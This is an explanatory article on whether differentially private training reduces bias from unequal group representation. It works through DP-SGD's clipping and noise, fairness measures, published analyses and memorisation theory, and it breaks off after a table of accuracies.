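# Does differentially private training reduce bias from unequal group representation?

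## Differentially private training and the claim that it reduces bias

Differentially private training fits a machine-learning model to data while limiting how much the model can depend on any one record. Developers use it when the records are sensitive, such as medical scans or private messages. Ordinary models memorise some of their training examples, and an attacker who can query such a model can sometimes work out whose data it was trained on. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined the method's mathematical guarantee, differential privacy (DP), in 2006. In 2016, Martín Abadi and colleagues published DP-SGD, now the standard algorithm for training neural networks with that guarantee.

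The limit on each record's influence was meant for privacy, but it may also affect bias. Most studies report that private training makes models less fair, as Demelius, Kowald and colleagues note in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025). A minority find that gaps between groups shrink or stay the same. The argument for reduced bias starts from the fact that models often work worse for groups that supply far fewer training examples. If no single record can influence the model much, perhaps an unbalanced dataset influences it less too.

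### How a model learns, and what scarcity does

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, its parameters, written together as θ. A loss function scores how wrong the network's prediction is on a given example. The gradient of that loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, giving the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a random batch of examples, averages their gradients and takes such a step:

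θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (average gradient of the batch)

The learning rate η scales each step, and training takes thousands of steps. An example has a large effect on the parameters when its gradient is large, usually because the model still gets it wrong.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss without regard to group membership, so a model can do badly on a small group with little penalty. In *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (2022), Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues trained a model to predict hair colour from about 163,000 photographs of celebrities, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. A batch of 256 photographs would include about two of them, and a model that got every blond man wrong would lose less than a percentage point of overall accuracy. It can do well on average by treating a man's face as evidence against blond hair. Trained without privacy, their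 model reached 95.4% accuracy, with a gap of some 56 points between the groups it did best and worst on.

Group imbalance means that the training data has few examples from some groups. Class imbalance means that it has few examples of some of the labels the model predicts. For example, a model that identifies species may have few training photographs of one species.

### What differential privacy guarantees

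Take two datasets, d and d′, that differ in a single record: Alice's is in one and missing from the other. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and S any set of possible results, such as all models that give Alice a high risk of diabetes. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Researchers usually set δ below one divided by the number of records. The number ε is called the privacy budget. At ε = 1, an outcome with a 1% chance without a given record has at most about a 2.7% chance with it. At ε = 2, the limit is about 7.4%. At ε = 5, the factor is 148, so the inequality gives no useful upper limit for that outcome. Many experiments nonetheless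 aim only for an ε below 10. If ε and δ are both zero, the model cannot depend on the data at all.

The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, a strength that the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) highlights. For bias, though, it matters more that the guarantee is defined for one record. When δ = 0, applying the inequality repeatedly bounds the effect of removing k records by a factor of e^(kε). For 500 records at ε = 1, that factor is e^500, which is too large to be a useful bound. DP lets a model learn patterns shared by many records, as it must for the model to be useful, and a skew in the data is one such pattern.

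### DP-SGD step by step

DP-SGD alters ordinary SGD in two places, clipping and noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, set the procedure out as follows, with C here for the clipping bound:

1. Sample a batch, including each of the N training examples with probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch. Ordinary SGD needs only the average, so this step is slow: one of their image models took 8 hours to train without privacy and about four days with it.
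3. Clip each gradient by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), where ‖gᵢ‖ is its length. If C is 1, a gradient of length 12 shrinks to a twelfth of its size and one of length 0.5 stays as it is. The direction does not change.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the sum. Developers choose σ as a multiple of C.
5. Divide by the expected batch size, qN, and update the parameters as in ordinary SGD.
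6. Record how much of the privacy budget the step has used.

With a clipping norm C of 1, a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 256, no example can shift the parameters by more than 0.0002 in a single step, and the added noise masks even that shift.

The last step needs care because every update leaks a little information. Simply adding up the leaks would exceed any sensible privacy budget within a short run. The moments accountant gives a tighter total by using the fact that each example appears in few batches. Under this method, the total ε grows roughly with q times the square root of the number of steps. In one of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's runs, 60 passes over 60,000 small images took about 14,000 updates. With noise at 0.8 times the clipping bound, the total was ε = 6.23 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

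### The case for less bias

An ordinary network can fit unusual examples individually. In a skewed dataset, these include mislabelled members of small groups and the few records from which a model generalises to everyone who resembles them. Clipping in DP-SGD limits each example's influence on an update, and the added noise hides any pattern that depends on one or two people. The model therefore learns patterns that many examples share, so it should reflect fewer of the dataset's accidental features and less of its skew.

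The premise about memorisation has good support. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, trained sets of 200 models, each on the earlier records of a random half of the patients, and tested them on the same patients' later records. Models that had seen a patient's history leaned towards the patient's old state of health, and so more often missed a new illness. DP weakened the effect by an amount that depended on whether the guarantee covered single records or whole patients. When it covered single electrocardiograms, many later predictions still shifted significantly at ε = 1. When it covered whole patients, at most two later records showed a significant shift at any ε up to 1,000. DP also worsened diagnosis of unseen patients, partly because the patient-level version kept only one record per person. "Bias" in that study means an error tied to one patient's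 own history, and the study did not compare demographic groups.

Few authors extend this argument to social bias. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) do so most plainly in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, where they hypothesise that limiting the influence of individual data points "may weaken reliance on stereotypical associations". They tested a language model trained from scratch with DP-SGD at ε = 2. It showed less bias than comparison models when they measured whether it rated a stereotyped sentence as more likely than a non-stereotyped one. The improvement did not reliably extend to the text it generated or its answers to questions, and they concluded that reducing memorisation does not necessarily reduce unfairness.

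Other researchers support the claim for different reasons. Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues credited the noise with a "balancing effect" in an article for the software company SAP, *Differential privacy can improve demographic parity and equalized odds* (2022). Their later paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy* (2023), reports that gaps between groups typically shrink or stay negligible, provided that developers tune the model for private training. The survey *More Than Privacy* (2020) links DP to a theory of fairness, due to Dwork and colleagues, which requires that similar people receive similar treatment. This condition has the same mathematical form as DP, but it needs a measure of how similar people are, and such measures are hard to find. *Integral Privacy for Sampling* (2018) extends the DP guarantee to groups of any size and uses this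 to derive a limit on data-dependent bias. It also warns that ordinary DP, which protects individuals, is likely to obscure information about small groups before it affects information about the majority.

None of these works shows that a cap on single examples makes up for a shortage of them, and arithmetic suggests that it should not. Clipping limits the pull of each picture but not the number of pictures, so in the batch of 256 photographs the two blond men can have a combined pull of up to 2C, while the other 254 pictures can have up to 254C. Knolle and colleagues also cite work by Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang which suggests that models must memorise unusual examples to do as well as possible on data with many rare cases. If so, DP removes an ability that small groups rely on more than large ones.

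### The case that DP only costs accuracy

The rival claim has a mild and a severe form. In the mild form, private training makes a model less accurate but has no separate effect on gaps between groups. A research summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's site reports that private models show group gaps similar to those of non-private models with the same overall accuracy. A private model may therefore have a wider gap than the best non-private model but the same gap as an equally inaccurate non-private model.

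Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found in 2019 that private training reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups and for those on which the original model already performed poorly. They attributed this to gradient clipping and added noise, which most affect groups with few examples and large gradients.

Practical guidance warns that differential privacy (DP) can worsen outcomes for small groups. Google PAIR, a Google team that publishes explainers on machine learning, describes lower accuracy on underrepresented subgroups as an unexpected side effect of DP. The US standards agency NIST finished its guidelines on evaluating DP in March 2025, and Gary Howarth, a co-author, explained that small groups stand out more, so protecting them may take more noise. Slides on NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* list systemic bias as a hazard that DP can create or amplify.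 *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI by Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, lists DP under privacy, while its debiasing methods are techniques such as rebalancing the data or adding a fairness term to the loss.

### Three meanings of "reduces bias"

Part of the disagreement is over what "DP reduces bias" means. Some researchers may mean that the gap between groups is smaller than in the non-private baseline, the same model trained on the same data without DP. Others may mean that the minority group's own accuracy goes up. A third claim is that a method for balancing groups works better with DP than without it. Hansen and colleagues found evidence for this third claim using group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-served group instead of the average loss. Private training widened gaps under ordinary training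 but narrowed them under group DRO on four of five datasets, though overall performance mostly fell. They attributed the narrowing to noise acting as regularisation, which limits overfitting.

Private training can narrow the accuracy gap between groups while making the model less accurate for both. Suppose a non-private model is right for 95% of the majority and 85% of the minority, and its private version is right for 80% and 75%. Bias, measured as the gap, has halved from ten points to five, but the majority has lost fifteen points of accuracy and the minority has lost ten. This is called levelling down. It is a real risk in this field because a model that has learned nothing can give equal results for every group. Demelius and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments, note that very strict privacy can make a model look fairer because its predictions become more random.

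### The measures, and why they disagree

The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy of the worst-served group alone, and it reveals levelling down. Hansen and colleagues justify using the gap by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society makes its worst-off members as well off as possible. That principle fits worst-group accuracy better, because the gap can narrow while the worst-served group's accuracy falls.

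Theorists prefer to measure excess risk, which is a group's expected loss under the private model minus its loss under the non-private one. When privacy raises loss more for some groups than for others, this literature calls the effect the disparate impact of DP, a phrase that has a separate legal meaning. Loss depends partly on how confident a model is, so excess risk can rise while accuracy stays the same.

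Two further measures apply when a prediction leads to a yes or a no, such as a loan or a place at a university. Write Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the truth and A for the group. Demographic parity asks for equal rates of yes:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equalised odds asks for equal rates among people whose true answer is the same:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

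Studies report how far a model falls short of each, and for equalised odds they usually take the larger of the two differences.

A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. Groups A and B have 100 applicants each, of whom 60 are qualified in A and 20 in B. One model makes no mistakes, so it accepts 60 people from A and 20 from B. Another accepts 40 people from each group. All 40 from A are qualified, but only 20 of the 40 from B are.

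| | Model without mistakes | Model that accepts 40 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, A and B | 100% and 100% | 80% and 80% |
| Accuracy gap | 0 | 0 |
| Demographic parity difference | 40 points | 0 |
| Equalised odds difference | 0 | 33 points |

The two models have the same accuracy gap, and the other measures rank them in opposite orders. A perfect model violates demographic parity whenever qualification rates differ between groups. A model can also satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other.

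The two camps have tended to measure bias differently. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at accuracy and left other notions of fairness to later work. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues looked at demographic parity, equalised odds and the gap in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The choice of measure can determine whether private training appears to reduce bias. In their data on law students, where the model predicted who would pass the bar exam, private training cut accuracy more sharply for Black men than for others. The private model wrongly predicted a pass for more Black men and wrongly predicted a failure for fewer, so their rate of predicted passes went up. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues counted this as a gain in fairness, although it is a loss for these men when measured by accuracy.

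## How clipping and noise change a small group's influence

Private training can change a gap between groups only by changing what the model learns from each group, which depends on how much each group contributes to the updates. DP-SGD caps the size of each example's gradient, not each group's total contribution, so a large group keeps its advantage in numbers. Clipping can also shrink a small group's share of an update if that group has longer gradients than the large group.

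### What clipping does to a group's share

For example, a batch of 1,000 examples might contain 950 from a majority group and 50 from a minority group, with a clipping bound of 1. If all gradients within a group point the same way, their lengths add up.

Suppose the model fits the majority well but gets the minority wrong, so that majority gradients have a length of 0.5 and minority gradients a length of 4. Before clipping, the majority's gradient lengths add up to 475 and the minority's to 200, about 30% of the total. Clipping leaves the majority's gradients unchanged and shortens each minority gradient to a length of 1. The minority's sum falls to 50, which is 9.5% of the new total.

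Swapping the lengths reverses the effect. The majority's sum falls from 3,800 to 950 while the minority's stays at 25, so the minority's share rises from about 0.7% to 2.6%.

| | Minority has the long gradients | Majority has the long gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's sum, before and after clipping | 475 and 475 | 3,800 and 950 |
| Minority's sum, before and after clipping | 200 and 50 | 25 and 25 |
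| Minority's share, before and after clipping | 29.6% and 9.5% | 0.7% and 2.6% |

Clipping raises the minority's share of the total gradient length only if the majority's gradients lose a larger fraction of their length, which requires them to be longer than both the bound C and the minority's gradients. If every gradient exceeds C, all examples count equally and the minority's share equals its share of the batch, here 5%. Clipping can never raise the minority's share above that figure.

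The rise from 0.7% to 2.6% also comes entirely from shrinking the majority's contribution, since the minority's sum does not change. A developer could offset this by multiplying the learning rate by four. The majority would then move the model as much as it did before clipping, and the minority would move it four times as much, but the noise would also grow fourfold.

Long gradients mostly come from errors, so clipping helps a minority mainly when the model does worse on the majority, which is when there is least bias against the minority to remove. More often, the smaller group has the long gradients. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured this by training without clipping or noise on images of handwritten digits, with 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. Early in training, the average gradient had a length of 12 for the 8s and below 3 for the other digits. Clipping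 each gradient to a length of at most 1 would have cut the average gradient for the 8s to at most a twelfth of its length.

Xu, Du and Wu (2020) argue in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* that a small sample leaves a group with longer average gradients, which a uniform bound then distorts more. In their analysis, private training harms a group more when it has fewer examples, more distortion from clipping, or both. They also warn that the smaller group is not always the one harmed, citing a study of emotion recognition in which the harmed group differed between datasets, although that study used a different kind of private training.

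### When clipping becomes a majority vote

Clipping can also change the answer a model settles on. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy problem, which is to estimate the average of a set of numbers, 60% of them near 0 and 40% near 1. The right answer is 0.4. Training adds no noise and uses squared error, so each number pulls the estimate towards itself in proportion to its distance.

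Among 100 such numbers, 60 are near 0 and 40 are near 1. At the correct estimate of 0.4, each number near 0 pulls down with a force of 0.4, and each number near 1 pulls up with a force of 0.6. Both sides total 24, so the estimate doesn't move. With a clipping bound of 0.1, every pull shrinks to 0.1, and the totals become 6 down and 4 up. The estimate then falls to about 0.07, where the majority's pulls fall below the bound and their total (60 × 0.067) balances the minority's clipped total (40 × 0.1).

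Zhao and colleagues used adaptive clipping, which adjusts the bound during training to track the typical gradient length. As the estimate nears 0, the majority's gradients shrink, and the bound shrinks with them. Every minority gradient is then clipped to the same tiny length, so the majority determines the direction of each update and the estimate goes all the way to 0.

Clipping has in effect moved the estimate from the mean towards the median. The argument that clipping reduces bias relies on the median's resistance to outliers, but in this example the values it resists make up 40% of the data.

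### Noise and the scarce class

DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise whichever groups are in the batch, so the noise matters more to a group whose clipped gradients have a small sum. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's digit data, a random batch of 256 images holds about 28 images of a full class and two or three 8s. With a clipping bound of 1, the full class's gradients can add up to a length of at most 28, and those of the 8s to at most 2 or 3. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in any given direction, so the full class's sum is at most 35 times the typical noise along its own direction, and the sum for the 8s is at most 2.5 to 3.75 times.

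Images of the same digit differ, so their gradients do not line up perfectly. If only a tenth of each gradient lay along a direction shared by the class, the full class's combined gradient in that direction would still be 3.5 times as large as the noise, while the combined gradient of the 8s would be less than 0.4 times as large as the noise.

Training still works because the noise changes at random from step to step, while a real pattern moves the model in the same direction each time. Over k steps, the pattern's effect grows k-fold and the accumulated noise grows only by a factor of √k. This helps both classes, but the 8s start with a twelfth of the full class's effect, so they would need about 140 times as many steps to stand out from the noise as clearly, and every step uses up privacy budget.

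*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports the same effect in trained models. Private training preserved accuracy for large groups, whose patterns were stronger than the noise, but accuracy collapsed for underrepresented groups. The paper also reports that a model's dividing line between classes is less reliable for a small group even before noise is added, and that the group's examples lie closer to that line.

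Developers set the noise as a multiple of the clipping bound, so raising the bound to reduce clipping also adds noise. In the first example above, raising the bound from 1 to 4 would leave the minority's gradients unclipped and restore its 30% share. At the same noise multiple of 0.8, it would also raise the standard deviation of the noise from 0.8 to 3.2. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's runs, clipping alone or noise alone harmed accuracy on the 8s far less than the two together. Without clipping, the gradients of the 8s were probably large enough to outweigh the noise.

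### Splitting the cost into clipping and noise

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, worked out what one step of DP-SGD costs each group. They measured the cost as excess risk, the loss that privacy adds. Their method approximates the loss near the current parameters by a slope and a curve. If an update shifts the parameters by Δ, the loss of group a changes by about

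gₐ · Δ + ½ Δᵀ Hₐ Δ

Here gₐ is the group's average gradient. Hₐ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the group's loss bends in each direction. Inserting an ordinary step and then a private step, and subtracting one result from the other, leaves two extra terms:

Clipping term: η gₐ · (g − ḡ) + (η²/2) · (E[ḡ_Bᵀ Hₐ ḡ_B] − E[g_Bᵀ Hₐ g_B])

Noise term: (η²/2) · Tr(Hₐ) · s²

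In these formulas, g is the average gradient over the whole dataset, and ḡ is the same average after clipping. The subscript B means the average is over one batch, and E is the mean over random batches. The noise in the averaged gradient has standard deviation s. The trace Tr(Hₐ) is the sum of the curvature of the group's loss over all parameters.

An ordinary step lowers the group's loss by about η gₐ · g, and a clipped step lowers it by about η gₐ · ḡ. The difference, which is the progress lost to clipping, is the first part of the clipping term. Suppose the minority has gradients of length 4, as in the earlier example, and the two groups' gradients are at right angles, so that neither group learns from the other. Clipping then reduces the minority's progress per step from 0.8η to 0.2η, while the majority's stays at about 0.24η. The second part of the clipping term involves curvature, and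 Tran and colleagues found it negligible, partly because it contains the square of a small learning rate. They concluded that the harm clipping does to a group depends mainly on the length of its gradients relative to the bound.

Random noise is as likely to push the parameters one way as the other, so the changes in loss due to the slope average out. Where the loss curves upwards, however, the curvature adds to the loss whichever way the parameters move. The same noise therefore raises the average loss more for a group whose loss curves more sharply.

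Tran and colleagues traced curvature back to two properties of the data. For a linear classifier, the curvature at an example X is proportional to

‖X‖² · (1 − Σ fₖ²)

where ‖X‖ is the length of the list of input values and fₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. The second factor measures how unsure the model is. With two classes, it is about 0.02 when the model is 99% confident and 0.5 when the model is undecided. The same noise thus costs an undecided example about 25 times as much as a confident one. Undecided examples lie close to the decision boundary, the line at which the model's answer flips, and a small shift in the parameters can move them across it.

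Long inputs also increase the harm from clipping, because in a linear classifier the gradient's length is proportional to the input's length. Developers usually rescale each input to have mean zero and unit variance, so long inputs tend to belong to people with unusual values. In one experiment, Tran and colleagues added noise once to a finished model instead of during training. Groups with more curvature had larger excess risk. Rescaling each group's data separately narrowed the gap, but this requires knowing each person's group when making a prediction.

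To compare groups on clipping, Tran and colleagues proved that group a suffers more than group b whenever

‖gₐ‖ · (pₐ − pₐ²/2) ≥ (5/2) C + ‖g_b‖ · (1 + p_b + p_b²/2)

where pₐ and p_b are the groups' shares of the data. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and for small groups it is very hard to meet. In the example with 50 minority and 950 majority records, the left side is 4 × 0.04875, or about 0.2, and the right side is about 3.7. The minority's gradients would have to be about 76 long, against 0.5 for the majority, before the theorem applied. Clipping has nevertheless already removed three quarters of the minority's pull at a length of 4. A group that fails the condition may still be the one that suffers more.

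The proof also assumes that the learning rate is small and that the loss is smooth and convex, meaning bowl-shaped. Neural networks do not have convex losses, but Tran and colleagues checked their conclusions on networks with one hidden layer, trained on eight small tables of data such as census and bank customer records.

### Changes in the gradient's direction

Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, split the same clipping term again. Clipping shortens the batch's average gradient and also changes its direction. They call the change in direction gradient misalignment and argue that it is the main cause of disparate impact.

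In the example with long minority gradients, clipping both shortens the update and turns it toward the majority's direction. With the two groups' gradients again at right angles, the unclipped sum has a component of 475 in the majority's direction and 200 in the minority's. Its length is 515, and it points about 23 degrees away from the majority's direction. After clipping, the components are 475 and 50, the length is 478, and the angle is 6 degrees. The update is therefore only 7% shorter, but it has turned 17 degrees away from the minority's direction. A slightly larger learning rate would restore the length but not the direction. If all gradients had the same length, clipping would shorten them equally and leave the update's direction unchanged.

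Esipova and colleagues tested the two errors separately, without adding noise, on handwritten digits with the 8s cut to about 500 images. They trained one model with steps in the correct direction but of the length that clipping produces, and another with steps of the correct length but in the direction that clipping produces.

| Error kept in training | Accuracy on digit 2 (full class) | Accuracy on digit 8 (scarce class) |
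|---|---|---|
| Length only | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| Direction only | 96.8% | 84.1% |

The wrong direction cost the 8s 9.4 points more than the wrong length did, and the 2s only 2.2 points more.

Their theoretical condition uses angles. Let φₐ be the angle between group a's average gradient and the unclipped update, and φ̄ₐ the angle after clipping. Group a loses more than group b through misalignment if, averaged over batches,

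‖ḡ‖ (cos φₐ − cos φ̄ₐ) > (‖g_b‖ / ‖gₐ‖) · ‖ḡ‖ (cos φ_b − cos φ̄_b) + ‖ḡ‖² / ‖gₐ‖

In the running example, the left side is about 0.14 and the right side about 0.05, so the condition correctly identifies the minority as the group that loses more. The same example falls far short of the condition in Tran and colleagues' theorem. Their proof ignores the angles between gradients and gives every product of two gradients its worst possible value, as if the gradients pointed in opposite directions. Esipova and colleagues compared their own bound with Tran and colleagues' on census data in which one group did lose more from clipping. Tran and colleagues' bound was negative at every step checked, so it did not show the difference at any of them. Esipova and colleagues' bound closely followed the excess risk from misalignment.

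Their analysis, like that of Tran and colleagues, assumes a convex loss, and they acknowledge that their own networks do not satisfy this assumption. How much of the effect they attribute to the gradient's length and how much to its direction also depends on whether they calculate the shortening or the turning first, and neither order separates the two completely. The formulas also describe single steps, whose effects do not add up to the excess risk of the finished model. The digit experiment is therefore the stronger evidence, because it measured models at the end of training.

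### Where the two analyses disagree

Both analyses start from the same clipping term, and in both, clipping can harm groups unequally. Tran and colleagues attribute the harm to large gradients, while Esipova and colleagues attribute it to large gradients only when clipping them changes the direction of the update. These conditions often occur together in practice, because clipping changes the update's direction when one group's gradients are much larger than another's.

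Tran and colleagues also treat noise as a main source of unfairness, but Esipova and colleagues argue that noise errors tend to cancel out over many steps while direction errors accumulate. They point out that their modified algorithm, which shortens nearly all gradients by the same factor, had much larger noise terms than DP-SGD and still produced smaller gaps. The cancellation argument is weaker than it looks because noise cancels in the parameters, but its effect on the loss through curvature does not. Esipova and colleagues' experiments do suggest that this effect is smaller than that of direction errors, at least for the models they trained, which had at most about 120,000 parameters.

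Neither analysis identifies a group's size as the main cause. Demelius and colleagues trace that explanation to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov. When Tran and colleagues varied the ratio between two groups by discarding records from three datasets, neither the gradients nor the excess risk changed noticeably. Esipova and colleagues drew equal numbers of men and women from census records, about 14,000 each, and trained models to predict who earned over $50,000. Private training lowered accuracy by 10.6 points for men and 3.6 for women. The non-private model was already less accurate for men, so the gap widened from 11.7 to 18.6 points. Private training can therefore widen a gap even when the groups are the same size.

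It does not follow that numbers never matter. The progress of group a in an ordinary step is

η gₐ · g = η (pₐ ‖gₐ‖² + p_b gₐ · g_b)

Suppose both groups have gradients of length 1 and group a supplies 5% of the records. If the two gradients point the same way, group a's progress is η, and 95% of it comes from the other group's records. If they are at right angles, group a's progress is 0.05η, all from its own records. A simple rule for predicting income may serve both sexes fairly well, so discarding some of one group's records changes little. A model learns much less about 8s from images of other digits. This difference may explain why scarcity mattered so much for the 8s and so little in Tran and colleagues' tables.

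Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, put group size back into the theory. They analysed a small image network without assuming convexity or smoothness, which suits the common ReLU units, whose output has a sharp corner at zero. In their model, each example contains one useful feature and one patch of random noise, and minority examples have a different feature from majority ones. Their upper limit on a group's loss includes a privacy error proportional to

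1 / (γ · Λ · F)

where γ is the group's share of the data, Λ is a clipping factor that is smaller for groups with larger gradients, and F is the strength of the group's feature relative to the privacy noise. With the other factors equal, this error is 19 times as large for a 5% group as for a 95% group. Their lower limit on the expected loss also contains a privacy error that grows as γ shrinks, so the role of group size does not come only from a loose upper limit.

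These results depend on the stylised data. Each group has its own feature, at right angles to all the others, so the model learns nothing about a minority from the majority's examples. Group size matters most in this situation. Xu and Chen also tested the theory on 450 artificial examples in four groups, and the differences in loss between groups grew as they added noise. The largest group, with 44% of the examples, also had the strongest feature, and the smallest, with 11%, had the weakest, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of group size from that of feature strength.

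Xu and Chen's result also qualifies Tran and colleagues' finding that groups with longer inputs tend to lose more. In Xu and Chen's formula, a longer feature makes clipping harsher but lowers the privacy error overall, because the feature stands out better from the noise. However, Xu and Chen measure the length of only the part of the input that identifies the class, whereas Tran and colleagues measure the length of the whole input, including values that are merely unusual.

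## What has been proved about privacy and small groups

The analyses of clipping and noise describe DP-SGD, but other limits follow from the definition of DP and hold for every private algorithm. A better algorithm might therefore avoid some of a small group's losses under DP-SGD, but not those that follow from the definition.

### Group privacy

Under group privacy, adding or removing k records can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε). If δ is above zero, the bound also includes an added term, k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this term is about 0.08 for ten records. For thirteen records it exceeds 1, so the bound rules nothing out.

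This puts a ceiling on how well a private model can do for a tiny group. Suppose that a dataset holds k records of some group, that all k have the same label, and that nothing else in the data indicates whether this label is yes or no. Let p be the probability that the trained model gives the group its right label, whichever that is. Changing all k labels turns a "yes" dataset into a "no" dataset, where the answer "yes" is wrong and has probability 1 − p. If a changed label counts as one changed record and δ = 0, group privacy requires

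p ≤ e^(kε) · (1 − p), and so p ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−kε))

The table gives the factor e^(kε) and, in brackets, the highest accuracy it permits.

| Records in the group | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 (50.2%) | 1.11 (52.5%) | 2.7 (73.1%) |
| 5 | 1.05 (51.2%) | 1.65 (62.2%) | 148 (99.3%) |
| 10 | 1.11 (52.5%) | 2.7 (73.1%) | 22,026 (over 99.9%) |
| 50 | 1.65 (62.2%) | 148 (99.3%) | 5 × 10²¹ (over 99.9%) |
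| 500 | 148 (99.3%) | 5 × 10²¹ (over 99.9%) | 10²¹⁷ (over 99.9%) |

Under the add-or-remove definition, a changed label counts as one removal and one addition. That doubles the exponent and makes the ceiling higher still.

A simple private algorithm comes close to these ceilings. Let v be the number of "yes" labels in the group minus the number of "no" labels, and answer "yes" with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−εv/2)). Changing one label shifts v by 2, which changes the odds of a "yes" by a factor of e^ε, as DP allows. With ten unanimous records at ε = 1, this noisy vote is right 99.3% of the time, and with 500 at ε = 0.1 it is almost never wrong. Each record affects only its own group's vote, so a learner could run a vote in every group for the same ε.

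The definition of DP therefore prevents a model from learning about a group only if the group has a few records, or a few dozen when ε is very small. It cannot explain why a private model does badly on a group of 500 handwritten 8s. One reason is that DP-SGD learns from clipped, noisy gradients rather than by a vote. The other is that 500 people or images seldom share a single pattern, and may include many kinds of case, some of which occur only once or twice.

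### Why rare cases may need memorising

Feldman (2019) set out the long-tail argument in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* He models data as a mixture of subpopulations, such as photos of one bird species from one angle. A few are common and many are rare, so a dataset contains many subpopulations with only one example each.

Some of these lone examples come from subpopulations that make up about 1/n of the population. Learning their labels improves accuracy because similar cases will turn up again. Others come from far rarer subpopulations, and learning their labels barely helps. A learner that has seen one example of each cannot tell which is which, so it does best to fit them all. If nothing else in the data indicates the right label, fitting an example means memorising it. Feldman measures memorisation as the probability that the model gets an example right when trained on it, minus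 the probability when trained without it.

His main theorem puts a price on failing to do so:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ · (expected number of lone examples that the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average share of the population held by a subpopulation that appeared exactly once in the data. In Feldman's calculation for 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, with frequencies inversely proportional to their rank, about 17% of the examples were alone in their subpopulation. With ten equally common labels, a learner that fitted none of these examples had an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable error of about 15%.

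DP limits memorisation. If the most likely label of a lone example has probability ρ before the learner sees it, a private model gets that example right with probability at most e^ε · ρ + δ. With ten equally likely labels and ε = 1, this limit is about 27% if δ is negligible. At ε of about 2.3 it reaches 100% and no longer constrains the model. The theorem holds for any DP training method, and even under a weaker guarantee that protects only the labels.

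Feldman also calculated how this affects groups. In one case, a group with 50,000 examples and a group with 10,000 each contain 5,000 subpopulations. Without privacy, the lowest achievable error is 1.8% for the large group and 11.3% for the small one. Private learning with ε of about 1.8 adds at least 1.5 points for the large group and 3.5 for the small one, so the gap grows from 9.5 points to about 11.5. Most of that gap comes from the small group's scarcity of data. In another case, both groups have 50,000 examples, but one has 25,000 subpopulations and the other 5,000. Privacy adds at least 3.1 points for the more varied group and 1.5 for the other, so it can raise one group's error more even when both are the same size.

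The argument depends on rare labels being unpredictable from the rest of the data, because a model that can predict a rare case from common ones has less need to memorise it. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), reports that later experiments on images and text supported Feldman's theory, but that it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the benefit of memorising to new combinations of rare features, so preventing memorisation would do more harm to generalisation.

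### Accurate on average and wrong on the tail

Feldman's theorem concerns total error. *How unfair is private learning?* (Sanyal, Hu and Yang, 2022) uses the same model of data to prove a result about unfairness, measured as the error on the minority minus the error overall. In this model, a few majority subpopulations each hold a fixed share of the data, and N minority subpopulations divide the rest equally. N grows in proportion to the number of records, so each minority subpopulation stays rare however much data a developer collects.

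They illustrate this with a simple private learner that flips every training label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). It then predicts the majority label among each subpopulation's records, and guesses when a subpopulation has none. Suppose there are 100,000 records with yes-or-no labels. Eight common subpopulations hold a tenth of the data each, and 20,000 rare ones share the remaining fifth, an average of one record each. The expected accuracies are as follows.

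| | Common subpopulations | Rare subpopulations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flipped labels | 100% | 82% | 96% |
| ε = 1 | 100% | 65% | 93% |
| ε = 0.1 | 100% | 52% | 90% |

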